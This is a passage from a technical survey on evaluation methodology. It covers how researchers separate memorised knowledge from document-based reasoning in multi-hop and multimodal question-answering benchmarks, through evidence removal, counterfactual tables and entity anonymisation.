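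Success on the whole question depended mostly on the second hop. Across all the question types in the dataset, when UnifiedQA got only the second hop right, it still answered the whole question 46% of the time, and RAG did so 75% of the time. When they got only the first hop right, they answered the whole question 8% and 15% of the time, respectively. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were taking shortcuts. Even when both hops were right, the models failed the whole question 15% and 12% of the time. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings that help explain such failures. These studies found that a model often retrieves the bridge entity in its early layers but doesn't use it in the later ones.

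When the three systems that Tang and colleagues tested answered a whole question correctly, they still failed at least one of its sub-questions 50% to 60% of the time. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses made a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A system correctly answered "1999" but named the wrong film, *True Lies*, when asked for it separately. It had probably matched the band's name to a nearby date in the text, which requires no memory of the film. Strict scoring inflated the failure rates, which fell to between 38% and 49% when the researchers accepted close matches such as "City of Angels" for "City of Angels (film)".

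In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a much larger model, GPT-4. They gave it the documents for 150 two-hop questions. In 28.7% of them, it answered the whole question but failed a sub-question, compared with 19.3% for the smaller Llama-3-70B. They take this to mean that GPT-4 extracts answers from the text without reasoning. Their test can't rule out that GPT-4 already knew more of the answers, and they too scored by exact match.

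Jiang and colleagues also compared the models' answers. They asked a model the first sub-question, put its answer into the second, and checked whether the result matched its answer to the whole question. The final answers matched 36% of the time for UnifiedQA and 65% for RAG. Wrong answers are especially useful for detecting whether a model chained the two hops. If a model names Steven Spielberg as the director of Inception and then gives his birthplace, Cincinnati, as the answer to the whole question, it almost certainly chained them, because nothing else links Inception to Cincinnati.

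These older results show how to run the test, but not how much current models remember. UnifiedQA answered only 1.2% of HotpotQA questions without documents, far below the scores of recent models.

### Telling chaining from direct recall

Getting all three answers right without documents doesn't show whether a model chained the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues designed the SOCRATES dataset to test this. Because of the document search described earlier, a model is unlikely to have learned a direct link between a question's starting entity and its answer. But developers rarely publish their training data, so the search can't guarantee that a given model never saw the two together.

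The search doesn't catch answers that are common enough to guess. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore also asked versions of each question with identifying details removed, and discarded cases where the model still answered correctly. For the Inception question, such a version could be "In which city was the director born?", and a model that answers "London" is guessing from the type of question.

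From the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, they then calculated how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the steps, which they call latent composability:

```
composability = (whole question and both hops right) / (both hops right)
```

The wide gap between countries and years described earlier is a difference in this ratio. UnifiedQA scored 89% on the same ratio for composition questions in Jiang and colleagues' test, but that figure isn't comparable because they trained the model on similar questions and didn't filter out direct links.

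Newer models are better at combining facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that join largely unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always picking the most common answer would score below 5%. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 17% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%. The last two scores rose to 31% and 60% when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more room to compute.

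In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models about chains of one to six Wikidata facts, testing each model only on chains whose individual facts it knew. They removed chains with obvious direct links, such as those where the answer appears in an earlier entity's name. With reasoning switched off, three large open models (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) combined two remembered facts 37% to 64% of the time. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, all three models combined two facts every time.

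*ImplicitHop* also shows that memory can help even when the documents contain every fact. On six-hop chains, the models scored 2% to 6% from memory alone and 4% to 29% from a prompt with invented names. With the same kind of prompt but real names, they scored 36% to 71%. Some of this gain may come from real names being easier to keep track of, rather than from memory.

A model's ability to combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on invented facts failed to combine two of them without writing out the intermediate steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. Tests that train a model on new facts may therefore understate how well it combines facts from its original training.

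Applying the SOCRATES filter to new questions wouldn't stop a model from answering them from memory. The filter removes direct links, but the model can still chain the facts, which is easy once it can reason in writing. In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions that way, with no documents.

### Removing the document for one hop

A tester can also remove the evidence for one hop, as Tao and colleagues did, and check whether the model still answers correctly. In the Inception example, London appears only in the passage on Nolan, so a model that still answers "London" without that passage must have remembered or guessed it. If the tester removes the table instead, London is still in the context as one of four birthplaces, so a model that picks a passage at random will be right a quarter of the time.

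The tester has to remove the whole table, or at least the director column, and check that no passage repeats the missing fact. If the tester deleted only the Inception row, the model could still work out by elimination that Nolan directed Inception, because the other three rows pair three of the directors with other films.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, turned this idea into a formal test. For a question q with context C and two supporting facts f₁ and f₂, the model M answers twice, each time with one fact missing:

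```
M(q; C without f₁) → answer a₁ with confidence s₁
M(q; C without f₂) → answer a₂ with confidence s₂
```

If the answer with the higher confidence is correct, the model could have answered without connecting the two facts. For n facts, the test tries all 2^(n−1) − 1 ways of dividing them into two groups, or seven for a four-hop question. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points depended on connecting facts. The test was meant to detect shortcuts in the text, but a current model can also answer correctly by remembering the missing fact.

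In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) removed the first-hop document from MuSiQue questions and separately asked the model the first sub-question without documents, to find out whether it already knew the missing fact. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-hop questions before and after the removal.

| Setup | Model doesn't know the first hop | Model knows the first hop |
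|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.0% → 20.8% | 33.6% → 33.3% |
| Written reasoning | 40.3% → 14.8% | 40.2% → 30.0% |
| Trained on MuSiQue | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.5% → 52.2% |

Accuracy fell much less when the model knew the missing fact. With written reasoning, the model kept about three-quarters of its score when it knew the fact, compared with just over a third when it didn't. This is good evidence that the model filled the gap from memory, though questions with a well-known first hop may also have better-known answers. For three-hop questions, accuracy with written reasoning rose from 30.8% to 39.7% when the model knew the missing hop. Memory could at most keep the score steady, so chance or some other effect must have contributed to the increase.

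The scores in the column for unknown facts show that a model can also reach the answer without any memory of the missing hop. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same in *NeoQA*, which uses fictional news stories so that models have no real facts to recall. They gave models several possible answers, including "unanswerable", and removed the article that identified the bridge entity. When the models failed to choose "unanswerable", they answered as if nothing were missing in 70% to 91% of cases. The models were much better at noticing the gap when the removed article contained the answer itself.

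*Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that three models correctly answered at least 35% of the HotpotQA questions whose context was insufficient. In some cases, the context contained part of the reasoning chain, and the models seem to have supplied the rest from memory.

### Reading the results together

Suppose three imaginary models all answer "London" when they have the table and the passages. The other tests could then separate them as follows.

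| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question, no documents | right | wrong | wrong |
| "Who directed Inception?", no documents | right | right | wrong |
| "In which city was Christopher Nolan born?", no documents | right | wrong | wrong |
| Whole question, table removed | right | right | right |
| Whole question, passage on Nolan removed | right | wrong | wrong |

Model A doesn't need the documents. It may have chained the two facts or linked Inception directly to London. The SOCRATES filter would reject this question, because Wikipedia's article on Nolan mentions both the film and the city. Model B can name the director from memory but has to read the passage for his birthplace, so the question tests only one hop of reading for this model. Model C gave the right answer without the table even though it couldn't name the director. It probably guessed among the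 four birthplaces, and repeating the test with the passages in a different order could help confirm this.

In most cases, a tester can count a hop as available from memory if the model answers the hop's sub-question without documents and still answers the whole question after the hop's evidence is removed. If the model answers the whole question without that evidence but fails the sub-question, the tester should check for a clue in the remaining text or a lucky guess before attributing the answer to memory. If the model answers the sub-question but not the whole question, it can recall the fact but didn't use it in that run, and a prompt that allows written reasoning may change the result.

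## Memory shortcuts in questions over tables and charts

When the supplied context includes a table, models can often recall names, years and other well-known facts about famous entities from memory, but not most exact figures. In the worked example, a model that has memorized basic facts about Inception can give its year and director without seeing the row. If the table also gave each film's takings in its third weekend, the model would probably fail on that column, because few texts repeat such figures.

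Many questions about numbers don't require the exact number, though. The answer to "Which of these three companies had the highest sales in 2019?" depends on a ranking, and a model can often get it right by knowing which company is largest. "Did the company's sales rise every year?" requires only a rough idea of how the company has done. A benchmark can therefore contain thousands of numbers that no model has memorised and still include questions that a model can answer from memory.

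These questions also often combine a table with text, photographs or charts, and researchers call each type of material a modality. The usual test for shortcuts removes only one modality, such as the charts. This test, like removing the evidence for one hop, can't show by itself whether a model remembered the missing information or answered without needing it.

### Recalling a table without seeing it

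The most direct evidence that models can recall the contents of tables comes from a test that gives them no table. *TANQ*, by Akhtar, Pang and colleagues, asked models to answer questions by building a table from facts on several Wikipedia pages. One question asks which Indian films Kamal Haasan both wrote and directed, who composed the music for each, and when each came out. The answer has one row per film. The models answered the same questions once without any documents and once with evidence for every cell, mixed with evidence for other questions. The paper reports both scores for three of the five models. The scores are F1 out of 100, and the human score comes from 100 answer tables.

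| Answered by | No documents | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 47.6 | – |
| Gemini Pro | 32.0 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 30.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 9B | 27.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 45.9 |
| People | – | 73.0 |

Gemini Pro did almost as well from memory as with the evidence. PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023, scored 34.5 with tools for searching Wikipedia, well below its score from memory. It often stopped searching after finding a few of the rows it needed.

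TANQ's F1 gives partial credit for answers close to the reference, so PaLM-2's score of 47.6 doesn't mean that it recalled 47.6% of the cells. A running time of 128 minutes instead of 129 loses very little, so rough memory scores higher than it would under exact match. PaLM-2 may also have had an advantage because Akhtar and colleagues used it to check evidence and rephrase questions when they built the dataset. The other four models had no such role and still scored between 24.6 and 32.0.

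The questions in HybridQA and OTT-QA, two older benchmarks that combine Wikipedia tables with passages, are about the kinds of facts that models recall best. The most common answers in HybridQA are place names, followed by numbers, dates and people's names. But a plain closed-book test can fail to detect memorized answers in HybridQA, because the questions are written for a reader who has the table. For example, a model that knows where Nolan was born may still fail to answer "In which city was the director of the 2010 film born?" without the table of four films, because the question doesn't name the film.

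WikiTableQuestions, a 2015 set of questions about single Wikipedia tables, has the same problem. OTT-QA avoids it because its builders reworded HybridQA's questions to make sense on their own, as Wang and colleagues explain. For HybridQA and WikiTableQuestions, a tester can add the table's title and any other missing context to the question before removing the table.

The results on LAKEQA, Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, may also reflect answers from memory. Each question requires an average of about 13 documents, mostly from US government data, and the model has to find them itself. DeepSeek-R1 answered 16% of the 1,007 questions correctly, or about 161, but opened an average of 0.42% of the documents each question required. At that average, it could have opened all the required documents for at most four questions. The other correct answers must have come from memory, guesses, text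 in the search results, or documents that the annotators hadn't listed. A closed-book run would help distinguish these sources.

### Taking away the images or charts

MultiModalQA, a 2021 benchmark, combines text, tables and images from Wikipedia. Only 205 of its questions, or about 0.8%, require all three. In *FCMR*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2024) gave these questions to GPT-4o with and without the images. It answered about 130 correctly with the images (63.4% exact match) and about 89 without them (43.4%). Choosing a random word from the question, text or table scored 0.

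One question refers to a team with a skull in its logo. GPT-4o correctly answered "Milwaukee Admirals" without seeing the logo. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model already knew facts it was supposed to get from the images, and they attribute this to the benchmark's reliance on Wikipedia.

Memory could plausibly explain the skull logo answer, but it may not explain all 89 correct answers, because GPT-4o still had the text and the table. Suppose the Inception question asked about "the 2010 film whose poster shows a city street". The year alone would identify the right row, so a model could find the answer without the poster or any memory of it. Kim and colleagues compared only random choice, no images and all images. They could have separated the two explanations by also removing the text and tables, or by asking about the image separately, as in "Which ice hockey team has a skull in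 its logo?".

Kim and colleagues then built a new benchmark, also called FCMR, from financial material that they expected to be less familiar to models. They matched annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to figures from Compustat, a database of financial statements. Each item covers three companies and contains excerpts from their reports, a table of figures for 2019 to 2023, and a chart. A program draws the chart from one column of the table and then deletes that column, so those figures appear only in the chart.

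The model must say which of three statements about the companies are true, and it gets credit only if it judges all three correctly. There are eight possible answers, from "none" to "all three". In the 714 items at the Hard level, judging each statement requires the text, the table and the chart. One example statement is about the company with the smallest current assets in the years when a certain figure for Abbott Laboratories was below 730.5. It claims that this company is entitled to $43 million in sublease income.

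Kim and colleagues repeated their test by removing the charts from the Hard items.

| Questions given to GPT-4o | Random choice | Without images or charts | With images or charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModalQA, all three modalities (EM) | 0.0 | 43.4 | 63.4 |
| FCMR, Hard level (accuracy) | 12.28 | 14.71 | 24.37 |

Because GPT-4o fell almost to chance without the charts, they describe FCMR as relatively robust against contamination. The size of the drop doesn't show this, since GPT-4o lost 20 points on MultiModalQA and only about 10 on FCMR. With charts, it was only 12 points above chance on FCMR, so it had little to lose. A fairer comparison is the share of the above-chance score that survived. GPT-4o kept 68% of it on MultiModalQA and only 20% on FCMR:

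```
MultiModalQA:   (43.4 − 0) / (63.4 − 0)               ≈ 0.68
FCMR, Hard:     (14.71 − 12.28) / (24.37 − 12.28)     ≈ 0.20
```

This comparison favours FCMR, but the prompt may have produced much of the difference. Under FCMR's standard prompt, the model must not use outside knowledge and must treat a statement as false if the material doesn't contain enough information to judge it. If Kim and colleagues used this prompt without the charts, a model that followed it would usually have answered "none". They had spread the correct answers evenly over the eight options, so always answering "none" would score about 12.5%. A model could therefore have memorised every figure in the missing charts and still score near chance by following the instructions. MultiModalQA requires short written answers, so it has no default reply that guarantees a chance score.

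GPT-4o's remaining 2.4 points above chance aren't clear evidence of memory either. With 714 items, its score of 14.71 has a 95% margin of about ±2.6, so it may have been guessing. It could also have used the table. The builders made false statements by swapping in another company from the same item, and a model can reject such a statement without the chart if the table rules that company out.

A model could also answer more of FCMR from memory than its unfamiliar sources suggest. FCMR keeps the companies' real names, and all are among the 101 largest by 2023 sales of those with complete records. Many of its statements concern rankings and trends. One Easy statement is that US Foods had the lowest income taxes of its group in 2019, and another is that Salesforce's selling and administrative expenses rose every year from 2020 to 2023. A model could guess at both from general knowledge of the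 companies. The statements use Compustat's column codes, such as "txt" for income taxes and "xsga" for selling and administrative expenses, which may make recall harder. Rewriting the codes in plain English could therefore raise models' scores when they aren't shown the charts.

So the experiment supports the claim that GPT-4o needed the charts to do better than chance under FCMR's instructions, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o didn't know what the charts contained. A better test would use a model that can read the charts well and ask it for a best guess. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 43% on 100 Hard items with their charts, so its score could drop much further without them.

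### Pictures inside tables

*MMTABREAL* (Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 4,021 human-written questions about 500 real tables. Each table contains an average of 24 images, such as flags, logos, portraits and small charts. One table of English football results uses badges to identify the clubs, so a model has to recognise Chelsea's badge to find the right row and answer a question about the club's longest winning streak.

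Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues ran the questions with the images removed, with the images in place, and with each image replaced by an accurate name or description. The third version shows how well a model can do when it doesn't have to recognise pictures. They didn't run it for questions about an image's appearance. The table gives EM for GPT-4o mini.

| What the question involves | Images removed | Images in place | Images replaced with text |
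|---|---|---|---|
| Names something shown in an image | 34.0 | 46.9 | 66.0 |
| Needs an image only for a step in between | 24.1 | 36.4 | 50.6 |
| Has an answer shown in an image | 39.0 | 47.7 | 68.1 |
| Asks about an image's appearance | 27.0 | 40.4 | – |

Without the images, GPT-4o mini scored between two-thirds and four-fifths of what it scored with them, but only about half of what it scored when text replaced them. The first comparison makes the benchmark look easier to answer without images than it is, because GPT-4o mini often failed to use the images when it had them. FCMR's test has the same weakness. The comparison with text is also imperfect, because the prompts for the two text-only runs included a worked example and the prompt with images didn't.

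Questions whose answer appears in an image are the most revealing, because removing the images also removes the answer unless the text repeats it. GPT-4o mini still got 39% of these questions right without the images. It may have used a memory shortcut, recognising a row from its other cells. For example, it could identify a football club that the table no longer names from the club's points and goals in a given season. However, some answers do appear in the text, and others are easy to guess, such as "red" for the colour of a club's badge.

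As in a closed-book test, the results also depend on how willing a model is to guess. With the images removed, GPT-4o mini replied "unknown" to 46% of the questions, and Mixtral, an open model, to 12%. Mixtral had the higher overall EM, at about 34% compared with 31% when the question types are weighted by their frequency. But assuming no "unknown" reply counted as correct, GPT-4o mini was right about 58% of the time when it gave an answer, and Mixtral about 39%. Mixtral's higher EM therefore doesn't show that it knew more, since it may simply have guessed more often.

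Tables made from Wikipedia seem to be easier to complete from memory. MMTabQA, an earlier benchmark, adds images to tables from older text datasets, including HybridQA. Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer to 62.7% of MMTabQA's questions with the images removed and 78.5% with text in their place, so it kept 80% of its score without the images. On MMTabReal, the best scores for the same two versions were 38.9% and 66.0%, so the best score without images was 59% of the best score with text. Part of this difference may come from the models, because the MMTabReal tests used Mixtral and GPT-4o mini, which are less capable than GPT-4o.

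### Letters in place of names in OMHBench

Kim, Bang and colleagues (2025) followed FCMR with *OMHBench*, a benchmark of 6,144 questions that combine text, images and speech. They replaced every entity's name with a letter code such as B or X, and cite the FCMR findings as their reason. The figures are real and describe companies, countries, cities and foods.

Each question uses three small tables that list the same ten entities but give different facts about them. One table becomes a written report, another a chart and the third a recorded conversation. In half of the questions, the first hop is to find the entity with a certain value in one table, such as the company whose goodwill is 8,314. The second is to find another entity by comparing the first with the others in a second table. The third is to read a figure for that second entity from the last table. Every answer is a whole number.

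Kim, Bang and colleagues checked for shortcuts by removing a modality and giving the questions to Gemini 3 Flash. The model could still answer about 70% to 80% of the questions in five earlier benchmarks that combine images or video with sound, but almost none of those in OMHBench. Its score on OMHBench could drop a long way, unlike GPT-4o's on FCMR, because with all the material it scored 78% on one half of the benchmark and 49% on the other.

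The comparison doesn't show how much the letters contributed. OMHBench differs from the earlier benchmarks in several ways at once, and Kim, Bang and colleagues themselves credit the multi-hop design with removing the shortcuts. The earlier benchmarks also give answer options, which make guessing easier. If a question has four options and counts as solvable when the model succeeds either without the images or without the sound, random guesses on both runs would make 44% of the questions look solvable:

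```
1 − (3/4)² ≈ 0.44
```

A model has almost no chance of guessing a number such as 18,592. Many questions in the earlier benchmarks may also need only one modality, in which case no memory is involved.

Neither the study nor its appendices include a version of OMHBench with real names. Running the same questions with the names restored would isolate the effect of replacing them with letters. The structure of the questions suggests this effect might be small. The questions contain no names, so a model without the first table would have to remember, for example, which company had goodwill of exactly 8,314. Without the last table, it would have to remember the exact figure that answers the question.

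Real names would probably help most with the middle hop, which only compares sizes. The companies include Microsoft and Zoetis, a maker of animal medicines. A model could often guess from memory which has the higher revenue, because Microsoft is far larger. When "B" and "X" replace the names, the model can't use that memory unless it first works out which companies the letters stand for. Replacing names with letters might therefore matter more in a benchmark that mainly asks for rankings or names than in OMHBench.

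### Tables with altered facts

If the facts in a table are changed, and not just the names, a model that answers from memory will get the wrong answer. Material changed in this way is called counterfactual context. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in 10,130 questions that combine tables, text and knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as Wikidata.

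One method replaces a cell in a Wikipedia table with another entry from the same column, for example making London the capital of France. It then edits the Wikipedia passage on London to place the city in the United States instead of the United Kingdom. Finally, it changes a fact connected to the United States in the knowledge graph. A question that starts from France leads through London and the United States to this altered fact. A model that instead recalls that France's capital is Paris, or that London is in the United Kingdom, will not reach it. Other questions follow the same chain backwards.

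Chu and colleagues tested 14 models and scored each model's final answers and the chains of entities it gave to explain them. The table gives scores for six of the models, averaged over the six possible orders of the three sources.

| Model | Correct answer (EM) | Correct chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2% | 65.1% |
| o3 | 85.0% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.8% | 34.7% |
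| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 20.5% |

All 14 models did worse on the chain than on the final answer. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a wrong entity in the chain but still answered correctly. Chu and colleagues conclude that correct answers don't always rest on correct reasoning from the supplied material. Memory probably doesn't explain this gap, because the correct answer depends on facts that are false in the real world. The models more likely found the answer in the text without following every hop, or wrote down an incomplete chain.

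Memory could instead explain some of the wrong answers. GPT-5 failed 23% of the questions, and in some of them it may have relied on what it knew about London rather than on the passage. But the main results don't include a run with the original facts, so they don't show how many of these questions GPT-5 would have failed anyway. The material for each question averages about 8,300 tokens, long enough that ordinary reading errors are also possible. Counting how often the wrong answers matched the real-world facts, as Tighidet and colleagues did for single documents, would give a better estimate of how many errors came from memory.

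Qwen3-8B scored 49.3%, and a modified version that Chu and colleagues trained on similar questions scored 90.7%. The trained model may have learned to rely on the supplied facts over its memory, or it may only have learned to find information across three kinds of material.

In this benchmark, an answer that matches the real world doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. If the altered passage on London still mentions the Thames or the British Parliament, a careful reader could infer from the text that the city is in the United Kingdom. A tester would have to check the rest of the passage for such clues before attributing the answer to memory.

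## Choosing what to put in place of a name

A builder who keeps an item's facts but changes its names must choose replacements for "Inception", "Christopher Nolan" and "London". The usual choices are bare letters, codes that state the entity's type, invented names, and the names of other real people, places and works. The table shows the worked example in each form.

| Replacement | Question | Table row | Passage |
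|---|---|---|---|
| None | In which city was the director of Inception born? | Inception, 2010, Christopher Nolan | Christopher Nolan: British and American filmmaker, born in London in 1970 |
| Bare letters | In which city was the director of K born? | K, 2010, R | R: British and American filmmaker, born in T in 1970 |
| Typed codes | In which city was the director of Film-2 born? | Film-2, 2010, Person-4 | Person-4: British and American filmmaker, born in City-3 in 1970 |
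| Invented names | In which city was the director of Ombrelight born? | Ombrelight, 2010, Tarvin Oskell | Tarvin Oskell: British and American filmmaker, born in Brenmouth in 1970 |
| Other real names | In which city was the director of Titanic born? | Titanic, 2010, Akira Kurosawa | Akira Kurosawa: British and American filmmaker, born in Oslo in 1970 |

The last row contradicts the real world, because James Cameron directed Titanic and Kurosawa came from Tokyo. Famous replacements therefore change the facts as well as the names. Wrong answers can then show which information the model used. A model that replies "Kapuskasing", Cameron's birthplace in Ontario, has answered without using the documents, while one that replies "Tokyo" has probably used the table and filled in the rest from memory. A builder can avoid the clash for people by using ordinary names such as Daniel Hughes, but this is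 harder for cities and films, since the training data is likely to include facts about most real ones.

The next table compares the four choices.

| | Bare letters | Typed codes | Invented names | Other real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks recall | Well, unless other details identify the entity | Well, with the same exception | Well, with the same exception, if the name is really new | Blocks the old facts but may bring in facts about the new name |
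| Keeps the entity's type | No | Yes, explicitly | Usually, through the form of the name | Yes |
| Reads naturally | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless it clashes with the text |
| Easy to confuse | Yes, if there are many | Yes, since codes may differ by one digit | Less so, if the names look different | Less so |
| Scoring | Exact match, but avoid the letter A | Exact match, after standardising the format | EM and F1 as usual | EM and F1, plus a check for remembered answers |

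The scoring problems are small but can distort results. The usual metrics ignore the article "a", so they turn a correct answer of "A" into an empty string. If a scorer deletes punctuation, "City-3" becomes "city3" and no longer matches the reply "City 3". F1 can also give a wrong two-word code partial credit. "City 4" shares one of its two words with "City 3", so its F1 is 0.5, which is enough to count as correct under the rule Bottman and colleagues used.

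Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, avoided format differences by translating the codes in each reply back into the original names before scoring. This works well for studying privacy, which was their purpose, but in a test for memory shortcuts it would give full marks to a model that recognised the film and replied "London", the original answer. A benchmark should instead compare the reply with the replacement name.

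### Entity markers in CNN and Daily Mail articles

Replacing names to stop models from answering reading tests from memory goes back at least to Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. They collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, whose websites add bullet points summarising each story. They made more than a million questions, each by removing one entity from a bullet point, and the model had to find the missing entity in the article.

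Some of these questions were easy to answer without the article. One used a headline about whether fish oils can help fight "prostate X", and a model that had learned common word sequences from the Daily Mail would fill in "cancer". Hermann and colleagues therefore used a program to find every expression that referred to the same entity, replaced them with a numbered marker, and reshuffled the numbers every time a model loaded the item. In one story, the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson became "ent212", the BBC became "ent381" and the producer he allegedly struck became "ent193".

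Reshuffling the markers stops a model from learning during training that a certain marker is often the answer. Random numbering also prevents a shortcut in multi-hop questions. If a builder numbers entities in table order, Inception becomes Film-2 and Nolan becomes Person-2, and a model can match the film to its director by number without reading the text.

The markers hid what the entities were, but a model could still answer many questions by counting them. Always choosing the most frequent marker in the article that did not appear in the question was right 39.3% of the time on CNN, compared with 63.8% for Hermann and colleagues' best network. Their conclusion that a model could now answer only by using the article, and that the scores therefore truly measured reading comprehension, was too strong.

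In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a simpler network that scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail, then sorted 100 CNN questions by hand.

| What the question required | Share of 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Matching nearly identical wording | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 |
| Inferring the answer from partial clues | 19 |
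| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Unanswerable because the program had grouped mentions wrongly | 8 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for people to answer confidently | 17 |

Only two questions required combining sentences, so preventing answers from memory had not made the questions a test of combining evidence. A careful reader could not be sure of the answer to another 25. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these to how the data was prepared, including the markers. One question asks for the name attached to a plane crash caused by pilot error and snow. The article mentions a small aircraft with three marked passengers, near three marked places, and any of these people or places could plausibly identify the crash.

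Hermann and colleagues describe a similar problem with questions that ask where something happened. One bullet point placed a car bomb "in X", and the article had separate markers for the city and the province. The reference answer was the city, but the network predicted the province, which the question didn't rule out. Typed codes would fix this only if the question also specified the type, as "In which city" does in the worked example.

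The numbering affected scores too. When Chen and colleagues renumbered the markers in order of first appearance, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6% on CNN and from 76.0% to 76.6% on the Daily Mail. They don't explain the gain, but under this scheme a marker's number shows roughly how early the entity appears, which is a useful clue in news stories. Another of their systems lost 1.2 points on CNN when they removed the feature recording where each entity first appears.

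Markers can also make questions easier by giving a model information it would otherwise have to infer from the text. *Who-did-What*, another dataset of news questions, kept its real names, and a network called the Stanford Reader scored about 46% on it. *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016) reports that the same network scored nearly 65% when retrained on an anonymised version of the dataset. The markers showed where each candidate answer appeared and which expressions referred to the same one. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers left the real names in place and added only signals for the positions of the candidates. The resulting systems did about as well as the network trained on the anonymised text.

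### The masked version of WikiHop

WikiHop, which Welbl and colleagues built from Wikipedia, was an early multi-hop benchmark with placeholders for names. Each question gives an entity and a property, such as the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai and "country", with a list of candidate answers and a set of documents. For the masked version, they replaced every candidate with one of 100 placeholders, so a document might describe Mumbai as the most populous city in "MASK7". A candidate keeps the same placeholder within an item but usually gets a different one in the next.

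They did the same for MedHop, a smaller dataset about interactions between drugs. The table gives accuracy on the full test sets.

| Method | WikiHop, standard | WikiHop, masked | MedHop, standard | MedHop, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Most common answer for the property | 38.8 | 12.0 | 58.4 | 10.4 |
| Answer most associated with a supplied document | 36.7 | 7.4 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
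| FastQA | 25.7 | 35.8 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| BiDAF | 42.9 | 54.5 | 47.8 | 33.7 |

The two shortcuts in the middle rows depend on the same answer appearing in many training items. One learns, for example, that the answer is often the United Kingdom when the article on London is among the documents. Masking reduced both to about chance. FastQA and BiDAF, two neural networks that read the documents, did better on WikiHop with masks than with names.

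Welbl and colleagues explain that a real answer may have several words, such as "United States of America", while a mask is always a single token from a set of 100, which makes it much easier for the networks to select the right piece of text. MedHop already used a one-word identifier for each drug, so masking offered no such help, and BiDAF's score fell. This doesn't explain why FastQA gained eight points on MedHop as well.

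The masks themselves could also help a model find the answer. In a further test, BiDAF received only the documents that lead to the answer, and it scored 86.4% on standard MedHop and 99.3% on the masked version. These documents mention few other drugs, and Welbl and colleagues suggest that BiDAF learned to look for anything that looked like a mask.

BiDAF's gain of 11.6 points on WikiHop therefore reflects both the loss of shortcuts and an easier way of giving the answer, so it doesn't mean that memory had been hurting the model. A fall in score could likewise combine lost memory with new difficulties. Both networks learned from masked training items, though, so a current language model that sees "MASK7" for the first time would probably benefit less.

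Masked WikiHop would also do little today to stop models from answering from memory, because it masks only the candidate answers and leaves other names, such as Mumbai, in the text. A model can use the memorized fact that Mumbai is in India to identify MASK7 as India and give the right placeholder without following the intended chain. Replacing "London" but leaving "Inception" and "Christopher Nolan" would allow the same shortcut.

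### Separating lost memory from unfamiliar names

An experiment has to compare several kinds of replacement to measure the effect of unfamiliar names alone. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) did this on five reading datasets, including HotpotQA, in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*. When the answer to a question was a person, an organisation or a place, they changed that name wherever it appeared in the passage, the question and the answer. The new names came from other answers in the same test set, from databases of real names, or from a generator of random strings such as "Uqlcs".

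All three replacements remove what the model knew about the original entity. Names from the same test set still look like typical answers, so Yan and colleagues attribute most of the first drop to lost knowledge. They attribute the further drops to names that look less and less like those the model saw in training. The table gives EM for BERT.

| Dataset | Original name | Name from the same test set | Name from a database | Random string |
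|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

On HotpotQA, random strings cost BERT 10.5 points. By this reckoning, only 3.2 of them came from lost knowledge and the other 7.3 from the strangeness of the new names:

```
lost knowledge:     60.0 − 56.8 = 3.2
unfamiliar names:   56.8 − 49.5 = 7.3
```

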